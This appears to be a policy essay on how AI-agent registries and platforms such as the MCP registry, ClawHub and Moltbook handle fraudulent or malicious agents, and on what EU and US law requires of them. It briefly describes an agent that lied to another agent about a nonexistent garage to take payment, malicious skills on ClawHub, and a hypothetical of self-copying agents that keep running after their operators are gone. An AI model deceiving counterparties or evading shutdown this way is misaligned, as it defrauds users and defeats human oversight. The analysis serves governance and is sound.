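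A narrow policy makes sense because a domain registry can only switch off a whole domain, not delete a single page or agent. PIR, the registry for .org, gives this as its reason for usually waiting for a court order in disputes over content, although it acts without one on a few extreme kinds, such as child sexual abuse material. If a hosting company kept 5,000 agents under one .agent name, suspending that name because of one fraudulent agent would cut off the other 4,999.

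| Service | Who can remove an entry | Stated grounds | Appeal | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Its maintainers | Illegal content, malware, spam, servers that don't work | A GitHub issue | Other directories may keep them |
| Proposed .agent domain | The domain registry | The five technical abuses | A challenge and appeals procedure | The name stops working everywhere |
| ClawHub | Its moderators | Breaches of its policy | A form for banned or disabled accounts | Installed skills stay on users' computers |
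| ERC-8004 | Nobody can withdraw the identifier | None | None | Each site that displays the ledger decides |

The ClawHub entries come from ClawHub's *Safety and Operations*, which also describes milder steps. Moderators can hold or quarantine a skill while its owner can still see the diagnostics and fix the problem.

### Whether copies follow

When the MCP registry removes a server, it changes the entry's status to "deleted" but normally leaves the text readable. Other directories that copy the list may then drop the entry, but the policy doesn't require them to. They also don't need permission to keep it, because publishers irrevocably place their entries in the public domain and waive rights they might have to demand erasure.

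Copies can also be slow to change. In *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*, a discussion on the registry's GitHub page, a member of the NuGet software registry team observed that other directories would learn of a removal only by checking the list again. If one directory checks daily and a second copies the first weekly, the fake garage could stay in the second for eight days after the registry removed it. The "deleted" status at least gives directories a change to detect, whereas a missing entry might look like a technical fault.

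Suspending a domain works better because computers look up its address through the same central records. The name stops working for everyone once their stored copies of those records expire, usually within a day or two. The seller can still move his agent to another domain.

### What EU law requires

The AI Act's transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. They fall mainly on the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system and offers it or puts it to use under their own name, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret these duties for agents. An agent that deals with people must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts.

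The second part would matter more to the developer, but it has weaker legal support. The Commission's summary of the article mentions only that people must know they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The duty might not apply to this sale, which was between two AI agents, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. However, if a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the agent should identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines include bots on social networks as an example of the systems covered.

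The developer's own agent also has a duty to identify itself to her at key steps, such as when she authorises a payment, including when it relies on another AI's output. A notice that the garage's confirmation came from an AI might have made her more careful, but it wouldn't have revealed that the garage did not exist.

It is also unclear who the provider of a home-made agent is. These duties apply to open-source AI systems, but not to open-source components that aren't AI systems themselves. OpenClaw needs a separate language model to work, so its maintainers could argue that it is only a component. Under the guidelines, a company that builds an agent for its own use is a provider, but they include no such example for a hobbyist who connects OpenClaw to a model at home. They exempt private individuals from the duties of deployers (those who use an AI system), but not from those of providers.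 The provider's duties could therefore fall on the maintainers, the hobbyist or neither.

Moltbook has no duty here as long as it only carries what agents post, though the Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve labels on AI-generated content. Developers of language models aren't covered either unless they also offer a system built on one, such as a chatbot.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000. Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the rules.

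### Which platform duties reach small services

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) regulates services that store or spread other people's content. Some of its duties apply to every host, and others apply only to larger platforms. *Exclusion of micro and small enterprises*, a page from the Bulgarian regulator CRC, defines a small enterprise as one with fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million.

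EdLaw's *Due-diligence duties for all intermediaries and hosting services* explains that every host must let people report illegal content. A host that ignores a well-founded report can become liable for the content, according to the legal site JD Supra. *The Digital Services Act*, a page by the Irish regulator CCPC, says that marketplaces where consumers buy from traders must also collect a trader's name, address and telephone number before the trader starts selling.

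| Duty | Small firms | Effect in the case of the fake garage |
|---|---|---|
| Let people report illegal content | Must comply | The developer can report the seller's posts |
| Give reasons for removing content or suspending an account | Must comply | The seller learns why he lost access |
| Report suspected crimes against life or safety | Must comply | None, because only money is at stake |
| Run an internal complaint system | Exempt | Neither side may have anywhere to contest the decision |
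| Publish annual moderation reports | Exempt | Outsiders can't see how many reports the platform rejects |
| Collect traders' contact details, on marketplaces | Exempt | The marketplace may not know who he is |

The last exemption matters most to her, because a name and address would let her sue. A new marketplace for agents is likely to be small, so it can let strangers sell without asking who they are. A service isn't exempt just because it is free to use, since the size test depends on staff and money.

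Meta's purchase of Moltbook affects whether the forum is exempt from the DSA's duty to identify traders. Moltbook was presumably a small firm before March, but the EU's size test also counts the staff and turnover of a firm's owner. The DSA extends the exemption for 12 months after a firm loses its small status, so Moltbook might keep it until March 2027. If Meta counts as the provider of the forum, the exemption has already ended. Even without the exemption, the duty would apply only if members could complete purchases on the forum itself.

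### US rules and guidance on identity

US law gives platforms more protection. Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what somebody else posted. It has no size threshold, so it protects a hobbyist's forum as well as Meta. It also protects platforms that remove posts in good faith. The developer would therefore struggle to sue Moltbook over the seller's advertisement, even if she had reported it.

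Section 230 doesn't protect a platform from federal criminal charges or from claims over its own words. Moltbook writes the instruction files that its members' agents follow, so it would have a weaker defence if a harmful instruction came from one of those files than if it came from a member's post.

The INFORM Consumers Act, in force since 2023, requires online marketplaces to verify the identity of sellers who make at least 200 sales and $5,000 in revenue within 12 months. It therefore exempts small sellers, unlike the EU rules, which exempt small marketplaces. The Act covers only new or unused consumer goods, so it doesn't apply to car inspections. A seller of goods could also split sales across ten accounts with 199 sales each, and the marketplace might never notice that the seller had passed the threshold.

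A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to deceive a person about its artificial identity to sell something or influence a vote. Like the EU's disclosure duty, it is meant to prevent people from mistaking a machine for a human. The fake garage's agent lied about the garage, which ordinary fraud law already forbids, but it never pretended to be human.

The EU and US rules described here do not require an agent to carry an identity that other agents can check. The most detailed official guidance, the Australian framework by Reid and colleagues, recommends such identities, but it is not binding and makes no policy recommendations. Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding could bring the parties together to create a trusted issuer of these identities, and report that no standards body has done so.

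### Open or gated entry

People who favour gated entry fear that open platforms will fill up with spam, fraud and agents that nobody answers for. There is evidence for all three. Moltbook had comment floods, ClawHub hosted malicious skills, and nobody knows who registered most of Moltbook's accounts. Reid and colleagues also consider agents that copy themselves, pay for their own computing and keep running after their operator has gone. Nobody has observed this at scale, but if it happened on open networks, no party could shut down all the copies.

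Review before entry would have worked well against the fake garage, because a reviewer who asked for a business registration or phoned the garage might have exposed it in ten minutes. At ten minutes per entry, the MCP registry, which was gaining roughly 195 servers a day last summer, would need about four reviewers working eight hours every day. A company could afford that, but it is a lot for a community project. Reviewing the 73,750 accounts that first posted on Moltbook on 9 February would have taken more than 1,500 people that day. Review at entry also misses later changes.

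People who favour open entry worry about who would decide which agents to admit. Anthropic's terms for its own directory of MCP servers let the company choose which servers to include, test their security and remove those that fall below its standards. That is reasonable for a list inside one company's product, but it becomes a problem if an agent or service the company rejects has no other practical way to reach customers.

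Meta's purchase of Moltbook is the usual example of this danger. According to TechRound, Meta executive Vishal Shah told colleagues that Moltbook's team had set up a registry where agents are "verified and tethered to human owners". The developer might welcome such a registry because she could have used it to find out whom to sue. But Meta decides what counts as verified, which would matter to an operator who distrusts the company.

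So far, Meta's purchase of Moltbook is weak evidence that Meta controls the market. In the first weeks after the purchase, Meta still required agents to sign up with an X account and didn't connect Moltbook to Facebook or Instagram. Moltbook has since lost most of its active agents, and an agent it rejects can still appear in the MCP registry or on its owner's domain. The danger of market control would be much greater if Meta restricted businesses on WhatsApp to dealing with agents from its own registry.

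A few firms could also shut agents out without intending to. If shops required an identity from one of three large companies, and none of the three had an incentive to vouch for agents on home computers, the developer's agent could lose access even though nobody had judged it unsafe.

In *Why .agent has to be a community bid*, Nemethi proposes community ownership of the .agent domain and wants to apply under ICANN's separate category for communities. Nemethi argues that a company-run domain would become what the project is meant to replace, but is promoting the bid and so has a stake in the argument. A community can also abuse a monopoly over names, so narrow grounds for suspension and a right of appeal probably matter more than who owns the registry.

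The disagreement depends partly on how often gatekeepers turn away honest agents. If refusals are rare and easy to reverse, screening does newcomers little harm. Nobody has good figures, and small platforms don't have to publish any.

### Middle courses

A platform can let everyone in but limit what newcomers may do. It could, for example, hold payments to a new seller until the buyer confirms the job, which would have saved the $180. A cap on each new seller's sales would be weaker, because a fraudster could get around it by opening more accounts.

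Buyers can set limits that don't depend on counting sellers. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations limit their agents' exposure to strangers, and the developer could do the same. If she caps her agent's total payments to unfamiliar sellers at $50 a month, she can't lose more than that to them each month, however many names they use. She would have to approve a $180 inspection herself.

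Shared block lists would stop the seller from moving straight to the next platform, but they also spread mistakes. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 agents are fraudulent, and a test catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. The list then contains

1,000 × 0.95 = 950 fraudulent agents

99,000 × 0.01 = 990 honest agents

so more than half of the blocked agents are honest. On one forum, a mistake costs an honest agent that forum. On a shared list it could cost the agent every platform that uses the list, which is the same power that critics of gated entry fear. Each listing should therefore include the evidence and an expiry date, and each platform should decide for itself whether to act on it. The seller can also escape a list of domains by buying a new one. A list that followed him as a person would be harder to escape, and a mistake on it would do more harm.

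Incident reports could help connect many small frauds. The developer's report might give the seller's domain, key and payment address, and a second victim could match any of them. According to Reid and colleagues, organisations tend to discover such incidents internally and keep them to themselves. Victims also need a record of what happened. Tech Policy Press' *Surprise, the One Being Ripped Off by Your AI Agent Is You* proposes that agents keep plain-language logs that their owners can read. The developer could use such a log to show exactly what the other agent had promised.

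Reporting is too slow for some incidents. If a malicious tool is spreading through several directories, somebody has to halt it in all of them. The Australian framework finds that no single operator can do this, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection for the interruption. Directories could agree in advance to pause new installations of a reported tool for 24 hours. A competitor could trigger a pause with a false report, but that would block new installations for only a day.

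Outside audits would test whether platforms enforce their own rules. The DSA requires them only for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Moltbook has fewer than three million registered agents in total. A voluntary audit could be cheap, since an auditor needs only a test account to check Moltbook's comment limit. Auditing the MCP registry would be even easier because most removed entries stay readable. An auditor could sample 100 removed entries, check each against the four grounds for removal, and count how many other directories still list each server.
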